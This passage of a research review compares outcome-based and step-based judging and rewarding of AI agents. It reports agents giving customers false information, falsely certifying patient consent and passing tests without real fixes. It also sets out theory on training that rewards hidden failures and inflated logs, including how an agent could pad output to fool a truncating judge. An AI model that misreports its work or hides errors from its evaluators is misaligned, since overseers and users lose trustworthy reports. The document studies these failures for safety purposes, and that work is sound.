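Between 27% and 78% of successful runs contained a violation, depending on the model and the task. Mistral-Large-3 had a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the shop tasks, but fell behind it when runs with violations were excluded.

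Some of these violations could have caused serious trouble. In one run, Kimi-K2-Thinking booked the correct flight but told the customer it left at 5 p.m., although the record listed 11 p.m. In another, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account and saw that the membership was regular, but passed the case to a human with a note describing the customer as a Gold member. Both runs earned full marks because the database ended in the right state.

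### Serious and trivial violations

Other violations matter much less. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) describe AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check the agent's runs against them. They tested it on customer-service runs by three older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved a perfect outcome score in 58 runs but broke at least one rule in 48 of them (83%).

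Many of these violations were trivial. The agent was not allowed to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule 449 times across 140 runs, which may account for much of the 83%. AgentPex also flagged the agent for telling a customer that a new itinerary "now makes more sense", because the rules banned subjective comments. But in seven instances, o4-mini changed customers' accounts without first verifying their identity. Counting runs with at least one violation gives these failures the same weight as a subjective comment.

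The number of rules also affects the count. For the airline tasks, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about the agent's responses and 36 about the sequence of its actions. The two lists can overlap, so a single mistake may lower a run's score twice. In one run, AgentPex also marked the agent down for not rechecking two cancelled bookings, a step from a plan the language model had predicted for the task.

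### Lucky passes in coding

Coding tasks often have no written procedure to check. *AgentLens* instead compares each successful run with other successful runs at the same task. It identifies what its researchers call a "lucky pass" as follows:

1. A program labels each step as exploring the code, changing it, verifying the change or bookkeeping.
2. It merges five other successful runs into a branching map of routes that are known to work.
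3. It scores the run from 0 to 100, based on how closely the run follows a known route, whether it goes through similar stages, and how often it goes back or blindly repeats an attempt. Every run that passes its tests gets 10 points for doing so.
4. A run that passes its tests but scores below 47 is a lucky pass.

Of 1,136 runs that passed their tests, 122 (10.7%) were lucky passes. In 42 of them, the agent kept trying things until something worked. In another 41, it made an incomplete fix, and the tests didn't catch what was missing. Nineteen were short runs in which the agent never verified its change, and five involved long, unfocused exploration. The remaining 15 were valid solutions that differed from the known routes. Without those 15, the rate falls to 9.4%.

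The exact rate depends on the method. The researchers chose the cutoff using a different version of the score, and the rate was 8.3% when they rebuilt the maps from a different selection of runs. The score also combines procedure with order and efficiency, so a lucky pass may not have broken any rule.

GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 both passed one task. GPT-4o found the faulty line, fixed it, added a test and reviewed the change, scoring 88. Claude Opus 4.6 made an edit and stopped without verifying it, scoring 33. Two other runs passed even though, according to the researchers' description, neither edited the faulty source code. Either the tests were too weak or the record was incomplete, and in both cases the pass is poor evidence that the agent fixed the fault.

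### Why the rates differ so much

Studies of customer service and patient care report very different rates of violations among successful runs, largely because they check different rules.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its rules from regulations in areas such as banking and insurance. For example, a US bank that requires a customer to confirm a disputed payment in writing must say so and give an address. Two agents can file identical disputes when only one tells the customer this. Across seven models, 80% of runs with the right result failed at least one procedural check. The researchers note that a failed check does not establish that anyone broke the law.

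At the other end of the range, Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, checked an airline agent's actions against a small set of coded rules. Violations occurred in 10 of 189 successes in one set of runs and 17 of 98 in another. The rules did not cover whether the agent's statements were true, which probably explains part of the difference from Cao and colleagues' airline results.

| Study | Source of the rules | Who or what applied them | Successful runs with a violation |
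|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | A model, from the agent's instructions | Model | 83% (one agent) |
| Yu and colleagues | Researchers, from regulations | Program and model | 80% |
| Cao and colleagues | The benchmark's policies, plus checks on customers' wishes and questions | Model | 27–78% |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | Patient advocates' notes on real cases | Program | 28% |
| Yu | Coded airline rules | Program | 5% and 17% |

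Using models as graders adds uncertainty. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 airline successes that the GPT-5 judge had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. The judge therefore raised few false alarms, but the review didn't measure how many violations it missed in the runs it passed. GPT-5 also graded its own runs, which had the lowest violation rates, and a review of flagged runs can't rule out that it graded them leniently. Models may also judge steps less accurately than results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, compared model judges with people on runs in which agents operated a computer. On whether a step completed part of the task, the best judge overall scored 94 out of 100 and people scored 98. On whether a step made progress, it scored 75 and people scored 94.

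Programs apply rules consistently, but the rules can be wrong. In a separate set of tasks, Yu's program found violations in 71 successful runs, and in 26 of those runs it had flagged the action the user requested.

Benchmark scoring can also be faulty. In one of Cao and colleagues' airline runs, GPT-5 correctly refused a customer's invalid requests and offered a new booking instead. The simulated customer accepted in a message that also ended the conversation, so the agent couldn't make the booking. The run scored as a success because the database hadn't changed. It would have scored zero if the agent had made the booking, which the airline's rules allowed.

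Vasudevan and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence because their study avoids several of these problems. One program checks each action as it happens, and another confirms beforehand that each case can be completed without breaking any rules. They also tested 14 recent models. Claude Opus 5 achieved every required outcome in 81.6% of its runs, but only 52.5% of its runs did so without a violation. Across all models, the share of successes with a violation rose from 11% in the easiest cases to 45% in the hardest.

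Most of the permission failures concerned patients' consent, and one resembles run E. A patient who needed a mobility scooter allowed Claude Opus 5 to contact the primary care office and sign a consent form for it. On the form, the agent certified that the patient had reviewed when the permission would end and how to withdraw it, but the agent had never raised either point with the patient. It later gave the patient's details to a wheelchair clinic, citing a consent that covered only the primary care office. All 16 runs that achieved every outcome in this case included the false statement on the form.

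This study also has weaknesses. A model translates the agent's requests into actions that the program can check, but the researchers did not measure the model's accuracy on the runs they graded. In seven hard cases, agents succeeded 52 times, but every success involved a violation, nearly always because they missed the same permission. The agents may share a weakness, or those cases may not make the requirement clear enough.

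### When the result is enough

The argument for judging by results is that the user asked for a result, and many rules are only a means of getting it. Sharma and colleagues describe an agent that added $248 and $259 itself even though its instructions required it to use a calculator tool. It got the right answer, $507, and anyone could check the sum. They accept that such disobedience can look desirable.

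Following a faulty procedure can also produce the wrong result. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested agents on written business procedures but excluded a set of warehouse tasks because of a bug in the barcode tool. An agent that followed the warehouse procedure faithfully would have been wrong in 41% of cases. A judge who checked only whether the agent followed the procedure would have rewarded those mistakes.

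The argument for following a procedure is that it protects people when the result would otherwise have been bad. Suppose one backup in 50 is incomplete, and replacing the missing files takes ten hours. Checking every backup saves an average of 12 minutes per job, so the check is worthwhile if it takes less than that. But in 49 jobs out of 50, the check doesn't change the result. A judge who sees only a successful result therefore has no reason to favour the agent that checked.

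Schabert and Peters found a similar problem in tasks where agents had to verify business customers. When the agents had the whole procedure in their instructions, 31% to 49% of their correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that bypassed it. A correct guess about an honest company gives little assurance that the agent would catch a dishonest one.

Some rules matter even when nothing goes wrong later. The patient had a right to decide who received their details, and getting the scooter doesn't undo the disclosure. The owner in run E had a right to accurate information before approving the deletion. Even if a complete backup prevented any loss of files, the owner would still have good reason to distrust the agent's next request for approval.

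Judging by the result is reasonable when the user can inspect all of it, can reverse it, and is the only person affected. The calculator example meets these conditions. A judge also needs to assess the procedure separately when failures are rare, slow to appear or hard to reverse, or when a rule protects someone's right to decide. If a rule seems wrong, the agent can usually say so and ask the person responsible, who can then change it.

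In these examples, the judge sees two equally good results and misses the violation. In other cases, the violation makes the result look better. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) contains tasks that an agent can complete only by breaking a rule, such as a rule against making a payment without approval. The people who could give approval are away, so an agent that follows the rule has to leave the task slightly unfinished and report why. A judge who sees only how much of the task each agent completed will prefer the one that broke the rule.

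## Whether training needs verdicts on each step

A judge with the full record of run E can mark down the whole run, or single out the false statement and approve everything else. The second kind of verdict gives the developer more information but takes longer to produce, and researchers disagree about whether training needs it.

### The credit problem

When a judge gives one verdict on a run of many steps, the training algorithm still has to work out which steps earned it. This is the credit assignment problem. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, makes no attempt to divide the credit. The agent tries the same task several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward. It then applies the result, called the advantage, to every step of that run. (It usually also rescales the advantage, which the example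 below ignores.)

Suppose the office agent passes 76% of its runs, and a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0. In one run it deletes current files by mistake, but the system hasn't emptied the recycle bin yet and the agent gets them back. The run passes, so every step earns 1 − 0.76 = 0.24.

| Step | What the agent does | Credit from one verdict on the run | Verdict on the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gets the owner's approval | +0.24 | Good |
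| 2 | Backs up the old files | +0.24 | Good |
| 3 | Deletes a folder of current files by mistake | +0.24 | Bad |
| 4 | Finds the current files in the recycle bin and restores them | +0.24 | Good |
| 5 | Deletes the old files | +0.24 | Good |

Training on this run alone makes the mistake more likely, but other runs correct for it. Suppose the agent picks the wrong folder in 20% of runs and passes only 20% of those, compared with 90% of the rest. The overall pass rate is then 76%, so relative to that average a pass scores +0.24 and a fail scores −0.76. Runs with the wrong folder average −0.56, and runs with the right folder average +0.14. A single verdict per run therefore makes the mistake less likely over many runs.

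Pass-or-fail verdicts may take a long time to discourage a mistake. If the mistake lowers the pass rate only from 76% to 71%, a developer would need about 1,200 runs with it and 1,200 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A judge who reads the step might spot the mistake in one run. If the agent passes just as often after the mistake, no number of pass-or-fail verdicts will discourage it.

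Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, reviews 69 papers on assigning credit to individual steps and argues that this gets harder as runs get longer. Agents' runs take from 10 to more than 100 turns, and averaged about 64 in one software-engineering setup. If a run fails because of a wrong tool call at turn 3, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the wrong call.

Sometimes the record doesn't contain enough information to assign credit to a step. Suppose half of all drives have a fault that the log doesn't record. The agent detects it, asks the owner a question on exactly those drives, and passes every run. The question might be essential on faulty drives and harmless on the others, in which case always asking would produce a pass rate 50 percentage points higher than never asking. Or it might be unnecessary on faulty drives and ruin the job on the others, in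 which case always asking would produce a pass rate 50 points lower. The log would be the same in both cases. Zhang proves with an example of this form that the text of a run and its result can be insufficient to determine even whether a step helped or hurt. A developer who can restore the exact state before the step can find out by running the task many times with and without it.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

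Much of the evidence on step verdicts comes from mathematics, where a step is a line of working. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The outcome version learned from the model's own solutions that reached the right answer, while the process version learned to imitate full solutions written by people.

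The researchers measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model got wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems where human raters found at least one wrong step in the solution. For each problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

| What the model learned from | What selected the solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
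|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Own solutions that the reward model rated highest | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

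Learning from right answers gave nearly the same final-answer error as learning from human solutions, and it needed only one to four tokens of labelling per problem instead of hundreds. But more of the correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. In one problem, the model had to find how many face masks someone uses in two days. It correctly found that the person uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled six to get the right answer.

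The trace error rates are imprecise. The 19.8% could be as low as 7.9% if both raters had to find the mistake, or as high as 31.7% if only one did, and the 11.4% could be anywhere from 4.8% to 18.0%.

The step-trained reward model learned from human verdicts on 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions. The outcome-trained model took whole solutions as input, but its training labels recorded only whether each final answer was right. Its predictions still matched the human step labels more often (85%) than they matched the outcome labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When the policy learned from the solutions the outcome-trained model rated highest, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% without any human step labels.

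Verdicts on steps therefore added little in this experiment. Most of the improvement came from the human solutions and from a reward model that was given the working. After further reinforcement learning, the two reward models had similar trace errors, 3.4% for the outcome-trained version and 3.8% for the step-trained one. The researchers warn that mathematics may be a special case, because bad reasoning there usually leads to a wrong answer. Elsewhere bad behaviour can improve the result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

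### Competition problems and false positives

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder problems. They trained reward models to pick the best of many solutions to a competition-style problem, and counted how often the chosen solution had the right final answer. They didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning.

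People labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous steps, such as one that was valid but unhelpful. The researchers collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. With the reward model trained on these labels, they solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. The outcome-trained reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

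The reward model trained on outcomes learned from about ten times as many solutions as the one trained on step labels. Its solutions were drawn at random, whereas people labelled steps mainly in persuasive solutions with wrong answers. The outcome labels also contained false positives, because an automatic check marks any solution with the right answer as correct, even if its reasoning is wrong. These labels train the reward model to score wrong reasoning highly.

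To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues used their large step-trained model as the judge and trained smaller reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label. If the judge makes no mistakes, the labels show the following:

| Label | Right answer, wrong reasoning | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check of the final answer | Correct | Incorrect |
| Judge's verdict on the whole solution | Incorrect | Incorrect |
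| Judge's verdicts on steps, up to the first mistake | Location of the mistake | Location of the mistake |

Training on step verdicts worked best at every amount of data tried. Training on the judge's whole-solution verdicts worked noticeably better than training on the automatic check, so part of the original advantage came from having a judge that read the reasoning, even without a verdict on each step. The rest came from knowing where the mistake was.

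The researchers consider the judge's whole-solution verdict the fairer baseline, since false positives may be unusually common in their mathematics problems. For agents, the automatic check may be the more realistic baseline, because many of the successful customer-service and patient-care runs described earlier contained violations, and a judge who sees only the final state would pass them all.

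### Working out step rewards from totals

In 2025, Jia and colleagues challenged the idea that learning from one number per run is fundamentally harder than learning from a reward for each step. Their method takes runs that have only a total reward, finds step rewards whose sums match those totals as closely as possible, and trains the policy on those step rewards. If two runs differ only in that the agent checked the backup in the first, and their totals are 9 and 7, the check must be worth 2.

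Their main theorem limits how wrong the fitted rewards can be about a new policy's average return. With probability at least 1 − δ:

error ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

H is the number of steps in a run, n is the number of runs, and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. By this bound, if each run is twice as long, keeping the error the same takes up to eight times as many runs.

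C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all pairs of state and action, of how often the new policy reaches a pair to how often the policy that collected the data did. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, the state records only the step number, and the data come from an agent that chose at random. A new policy that always takes the first option does so twice as often as the old one at every step, so C is 2. But its exact sequence of choices would appear in only about one in a million of the old runs. Earlier analyses suggested that learning from totals required coverage of whole sequences, which is far more demanding, but the theorem shows that coverage of individual states and actions is enough.

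This is surprising because the fitted rewards could overrate one step and underrate another and still give the right total. But different runs pass through the same state with different steps before and after it, so in some runs these errors would not cancel and the predicted total would be visibly wrong.

Jia and colleagues prove a similar result for preferences between two runs, assuming the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The bound on the error gains a factor of V × e^(2V), where V is the largest possible return. This factor is about 7 when V is 1 and about 110,000 when V is 5. Large differences in return are hard to measure from preferences because the judge picks the better run almost every time, whether the difference is large or very large.

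These results apply to runs that have already been collected. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that choose what to try next. They found that, under a similar coverage condition, learning from totals takes at most about H times as many runs as learning from step rewards, and that agents can also learn from preferences. But they also constructed two-step tasks where the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward if agents learn from totals, compared with roughly the square of that number if they learn from step rewards. Whether accurate totals are enough therefore depends on the structure of the task.

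Chen and colleagues also show that fitting a reward model first and then using it to guide exploration can fail no matter how many runs the agent makes, because the agent may keep visiting situations that reveal nothing about the model's errors. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting the rewards and the estimates of future value together.

### What the total must include

The totals in both papers include the reward for every step, so a judge who supplies a total for run E has to know about the false statement and how much it matters. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a judge who reads only the tally.

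This requirement explains much of the disagreement between the theory and the experiments. The outcome label used by Uesato and colleagues covered only the final answer, so a wrong step was not penalised if the answer was right. Unsurprisingly, their model learned to get answers right but still made mistakes in its working. The final-answer labels in the study by Lightman and colleagues also ignored the working, and using a judge who read it partly corrected this. Step labels still had an advantage after that, which is compatible with the theorem. The theorem allows learning from totals to need more data, and it does not guarantee that any particular neural network will learn efficiently.

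In principle, one accurate score can be enough for training if the run is fully recorded. When a judge reads summaries, what the record contains therefore matters before how many verdicts the judge gives.

The coverage condition is also a problem for agents built on language models because, as Jia and colleagues note, when the state contains all the text so far, covering every state amounts to covering every whole run. This conflicts with preferences about order, since hardly any two runs share a state once the state holds the full history. A small memory, such as a reward machine's, would ease the conflict because many runs would still pass through the same states.

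### Step scores for agents

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) compared step-trained and outcome-trained reward models on 485 questions that require several tools, such as a search engine and a calculator. GPT-4o supplied the training labels. Each reward model picked the best of 30 attempts by a small Llama model. The step-trained model picked a correct answer 42.65% of the time, compared with 23.89% for the outcome-trained model. When the Llama model was first fine-tuned on good runs, the step-trained model reached 60.25%, about 11 percentage points ahead of the outcome-trained model.

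These figures depend on how the researchers turned step scores into one score per run:

| Score for the run | Correct answers picked |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.25% |
| Average step score | 25.74% |
| Lowest step score | 23.68% |
| Product of the step scores | 23.06% |

Only the first method, which scores a run by its highest-scoring step and ignores the rest, beat the outcome-trained model. Nath and colleagues found that this step tended to come late in the run, where a high score was a good sign that the agent had succeeded. Using the average or minimum score penalised agents that made a mistake and then recovered. Using the highest score suits someone who wants the right answer, but a run with a serious violation in the middle could still get a top score. The researchers also compared the methods on the same benchmark they used for the final results, which probably overstates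 the best method's advantage.

*ToolComp* tested selection, not training. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a model judge's scores to train agents that operate a computer. The table shows how one agent did on new tasks after training on tasks in presentation software.

| Reward during training | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's own rules | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 35.9% |
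| SeekJudge, graded score for the run | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, graded score plus step scores | 38.8% |

Adding the step scores to the graded score raised success by 5.2 percentage points. Repeated training runs varied with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the gain is suggestive but could partly be chance. The resulting success rate was only 2.9 points higher than with the simple pass-or-fail reward.

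Wan and colleagues averaged the step scores, doubled the average and added it to the run's score. Every step then received the same advantage, so the algorithm could not use the scores to encourage some steps over others. In a run of 40 steps, lowering one step's score by 1 lowers the total reward by only 0.05. When the researchers also added each step's own score to its credit, the change in success ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points across six combinations of agent and software. Average success fell by 3.4 points for one agent and barely changed for the other.

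*FLARE* (2026) gives similar evidence for coding agents. It combines step scores into one advantage per run, and it beat pass-or-fail training on all four benchmarks tested.

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) more directly separates the possible benefit of a detailed reward from that of assigning it to the right turns. Training agents on a pass-or-fail reward lowered their average score from 0.522 to 0.484. A more detailed reward, spread evenly over all turns, raised the score to 0.563. Assigning that reward to particular turns gave 0.510, and shuffling it among the turns gave 0.513, so correct placement brought no measurable benefit.

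The likely reason is that when every attempt in a group fails, a pass-or-fail reward gives them all an advantage of zero, and the agent learns nothing from them. A more detailed reward can still distinguish a near success from a hopeless attempt. A reward with just three levels kept 96% of the gain over pass-or-fail training.

Other evidence favours rewarding individual steps. In *FaithMed* (2026), which trains models to reason from medical evidence, step rewards were the most reliable. The method compares each step with similar steps in other attempts instead of taking a simple average over the run. Adding step rewards after fine-tuning raised accuracy by 6.1 and 5.3 percentage points for the two models tested. Process scores for the whole run brought little gain at that stage and sometimes did harm.

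Rewards for each step may also matter more on longer tasks. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) tested search agents that received a reward at each turn for how much the answer had improved. Without these rewards, performance fell by about 4% on questions that needed one search step and about 15% on those that needed several.

*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) reports 68% success with a reward only at the end, compared with 54% with more frequent rewards, but attributes 70% of that gap to a different learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. Most of the rest came from giving rewards for routine turns, such as looking up information, that did not distinguish good runs from bad.

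The training algorithm matters as well. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested three reward frequencies in simple text games:

| Average steps between rewards | Score with PPO | Score with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 1.2 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Of two standard training algorithms, PPO did worse with moderately frequent rewards than with rare ones, while RLOO did much better. A single comparison between step and outcome rewards is therefore weak evidence about either kind of reward in general.

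### The price of a step verdict

Lightman and colleagues collected an average of almost 11 labels per solution. Labelling every turn of 75,000 agent runs with 64 turns each would take 4.8 million verdicts. Stopping at the first mistake in each run reduces the work. The researchers also point out that without an answer key, a judge has to look for a mistake anyway before declaring a solution correct, so saying where it is may take little extra work.

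Developers can avoid human labels by rerunning the task many times from each step and seeing how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues prove that this can lead to the best policy if the reward measures how much better an action does than the policy's average from the same state. Using the expected return after the action, without subtracting that average, can lead to a worse policy. Reruns take a lot of computing, and a step is rated by its results. If the recycle bin never empties, for example, deleting current files would appear harmless.

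In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train a model to label each step of a solution and then predict whether the final answer is right. They reward it only if that prediction is correct. Checking the steps carefully improves this prediction, so the model learns to check them. The method needed only 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. It should work less well for violations that don't affect the outcome, such as the false statement in run E, because noticing them doesn't improve the prediction.

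People also disagree about what counts as a good step. Even with grade-school maths problems, Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their labels because raters disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. Judging steps is hard for models too. On a set of computer-use runs with human labels, the trained judge built by Wan and colleagues found only a third of the faulty steps, and more than half of the steps it flagged were fine.

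A step score can also reward something other than good reasoning. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model on GSM8K and scored each step by whether its calculation matched one in a reference solution. Final accuracy was 63.7%, compared with 53.8% for training on answers alone. But in a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of the step-trained model's solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% for the answer-trained model. The step-trained model wrote long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves. A mixture of 90% step reward and 10% answer reward gave 61.1% accuracy and 60% sound solutions. The differences in soundness are uncertain because the sample was so small. *RSPO* (2026) likewise notes that step rewards for agents can speed up training but may conflict with the outcome the developer wants.

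Matching a reference also penalises a valid method that the reference doesn't use. Human judges can have a similar bias, because they have to understand a step before they can approve it. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where an algorithm can improve a chip's layout using measurements of its size and power use. Judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge, and an expert might reject an unfamiliar decision that works.

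The same bias has a benefit, since steps that people understand are easier to check for deception. Uesato and colleagues also argue that step verdicts remove one incentive to manipulate the judge. An assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction could get more reward by steering them towards wants that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, and later ratings don't count towards earlier actions, the assistant gets no extra reward for an action that makes users easier to satisfy later.

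## What training learns from a judge with a partial view

A judge who reads only a summary has to guess what it leaves out, so training can reward runs that encourage favourable guesses, even when those runs went badly. Lang and colleagues worked out what an agent learns from such a judge.

### How good a run looks

In their model, the judge evaluates a run in three steps:

1. The judge reads a record, such as an installation log.
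2. The judge forms a belief, which gives a probability to each run that could have produced the record.
3. The judge rates the record by the average return of those runs, weighted by their probabilities.

This rating is called G_obs, and it measures how good a run looks:

G_obs(run) = sum over possible runs of (probability the judge gives that run × its true return G)

The judge compares two runs using the Bradley–Terry formula, with G_obs in place of G. Standard training uses G_obs as if it were G and so trains the policy to maximise G_obs. The same happens with direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains the policy on verdicts without a separate reward model.

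Suppose an agent installs software, and the judge reads only the log. If the log is empty, the judge estimates a 60% chance that the installation succeeded without logging anything and a 40% chance that it failed and the agent hid the error.

| What happened | What the log shows | True return (G) | How good it looks (G_obs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet success | Nothing | 5 | 1.4 |
| Visible failure | An error | −3 | −3 |
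| Hidden failure | Nothing | −4 | 1.4 |
| Success with a showy log | Pages of detail | 4 | 4 |

The judge rates an empty log at 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−4) = 1.4. A hidden failure is worse than a visible one, because the user doesn't know anything needs fixing, but the judge rates it 4.4 points higher. The showy log is worth one point less to the user than a quiet success because of the clutter, but the judge rates it 2.6 points higher.

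Now suppose 75% of installations succeed and the agent can choose how to log successes and failures. J is a policy's average true return, and J_obs is its average rating.

| Successes | Failures | J | J_obs | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Visible | 3.00 | 0.30 | 0 | 2.70 |
| Quiet | Hidden | 2.75 | 1.40 | 1.35 | 2.70 |
| Showy | Visible | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
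| Showy | Hidden | 2.00 | 3.35 | 1.35 | 0 |

The ratings put the four policies in exactly the wrong order. Training would choose the last policy, which is the worst for the user.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The last two columns of the table show how far the judge's ratings are from the truth. A run's overestimate is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimate is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Lang and colleagues use the averages to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

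- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a larger average overestimate and a higher J_obs.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a smaller average underestimate and a lower J.

Hiding failures is called deceptive inflation. Producing a showy log is called overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to correct an unfavourable impression. The researchers compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

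Their main theorem assumes that a given run always produces the same record. It compares a policy that is optimal for G_obs but not for G with one that is optimal for G but not for G_obs. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any policy:

J_obs − J = average overestimate − average underestimate

The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so its difference J_obs − J is larger. That difference equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, so it can grow only if the overestimate rises or the underestimate falls. A rise in the overestimate combined with a higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a fall in the underestimate combined with a lower J is called overjustification. In the installation example, the difference rises from −2.70 to 1.35, with a third of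 the change coming from hidden failures and two thirds from showy logs.

"Deceptive" in this definition does not imply intent. The agent can learn to hide errors simply because runs with hidden errors earned more reward, without any idea that a judge exists. The theorem also doesn't quantify the harm the learned policy does, which depends on the task and the judge's beliefs.

### Trust and suspicion

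Lang and colleagues used two simple installation tasks to test whether a more suspicious judge would solve the problem, and found that suspicion helps only some of the time.

In one task, the agent has installed a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. A successful install earns 10 points, a visible failure loses 5 and a hidden failure loses 6. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge is unsure whether the agent skipped the install or tried it and hid the failure.

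If the installation is likely enough to succeed, the best policy is to try it and log any errors. The agent learns this policy only if the judge is more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. If the judge is less sure, the agent learns to suppress the error messages.

If the chance of success is below one in three, the agent should stop after the driver. But training never teaches it to stop, however suspicious the judge is. Trying and hiding any failure always looks better than stopping, because a hidden failure looks the same to the judge as stopping, and a success looks better. If the judge is very suspicious, the agent still makes an attempt that will probably fail, but it shows the errors to prove that it isn't hiding anything.

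In the other task, the agent may install NumPy, a Python library, and a normal successful installation leaves nothing in the log. Suppose success earns 5 points, or 4 with a long log, and a visible failure loses 1. The installation succeeds half the time. If the judge thinks there is more than a 30% chance that silence means success, the agent learns to skip the installation, because the silence still earns credit. Below 30%, it learns to produce the long log. The quiet installation is the best policy, but the agent never learns it, whatever chance the judge assigns, because skipping the installation produces the same silence without risking a visible failure.

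Changing how the judge answers may not help either. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which no pattern of verdicts leads standard training to favour doing a job properly. In rough outline, the agent can leave the job undone, fake it or do it properly. Faked work and proper work look the same, but attempts to do the job properly sometimes leave it undone. If the judge favours records that look finished, training favours faking, because faked work always looks finished. If the judge penalises those records, training favours leaving the job undone.

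### A judge who knows the policy

The opposite extreme is a judge who knows the agent's policy exactly, understands the environment and reasons perfectly about probabilities. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs then equals J, so the judge makes no systematic error about the policy as a whole. They call these conditions unrealistic.

In the first installation example, such a judge would interpret silence differently for each policy:

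| Successes | Failures | What silence means | Rating of silence | J_obs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Visible | Certain success | 5 | 3.00 |
| Quiet | Hidden | 75% chance of success | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Showy | Visible | Silence never occurs | None | 2.25 |
| Showy | Hidden | Certain failure | −4 | 2.00 |

The four policies are now in the right order. The judge could even rate them correctly without reading any logs, by calculating each policy's average return.

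But the ratings of individual runs can still be wrong. When successes are quiet and failures are hidden, every run gets 2.75, whether it is worth 5 or −4. The judge must also reinterpret silence whenever the policy changes. Suppose the developers collect verdicts while the agent still shows every failure, train a reward model on those verdicts and then stop updating it. The reward model gives silence a score of 5, so the agent can gain 8 points by hiding a failure that would otherwise score −3. Verdicts from a judge who was exactly right about the old policy can therefore train a reward model that strongly encourages a worse one.

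### Random errors and exploitable gaps

Some information loss only makes the verdicts noisier. In an example from Lang and colleagues, one action is worth −1 and another is worth 2, but the record shows the wrong action a third of the time, at random. The judge knows the error rate and considers both actions equally likely beforehand, so it rates a record showing the worse action 0 and a record showing the better action 1.

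A judge who saw the actions would choose the better one in 95% of comparisons. With the unreliable record, this falls to 58%, and matching the reliability of one verdict from the fully informed judge would take a majority vote over about 110 comparisons. But the better action is still chosen more often than not, and a developer who knows the error rate and the judge's beliefs can recover the true difference of 3 points.

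When the agent's actions determine what the record leaves out, collecting more verdicts can make training worse. In the installation example, more verdicts make training more reliably favour hidden failures.

Developers can therefore ask whether the agent could influence what the judge doesn't see. The customer-service study described earlier gave its judge only the first 600 characters of each tool result. The study didn't train agents on the judge's verdicts, but an agent trained that way could learn to issue commands that print 600 harmless characters before any error. If the system kept a random selection of lines, the agent would have less control over whether the judge saw the error.

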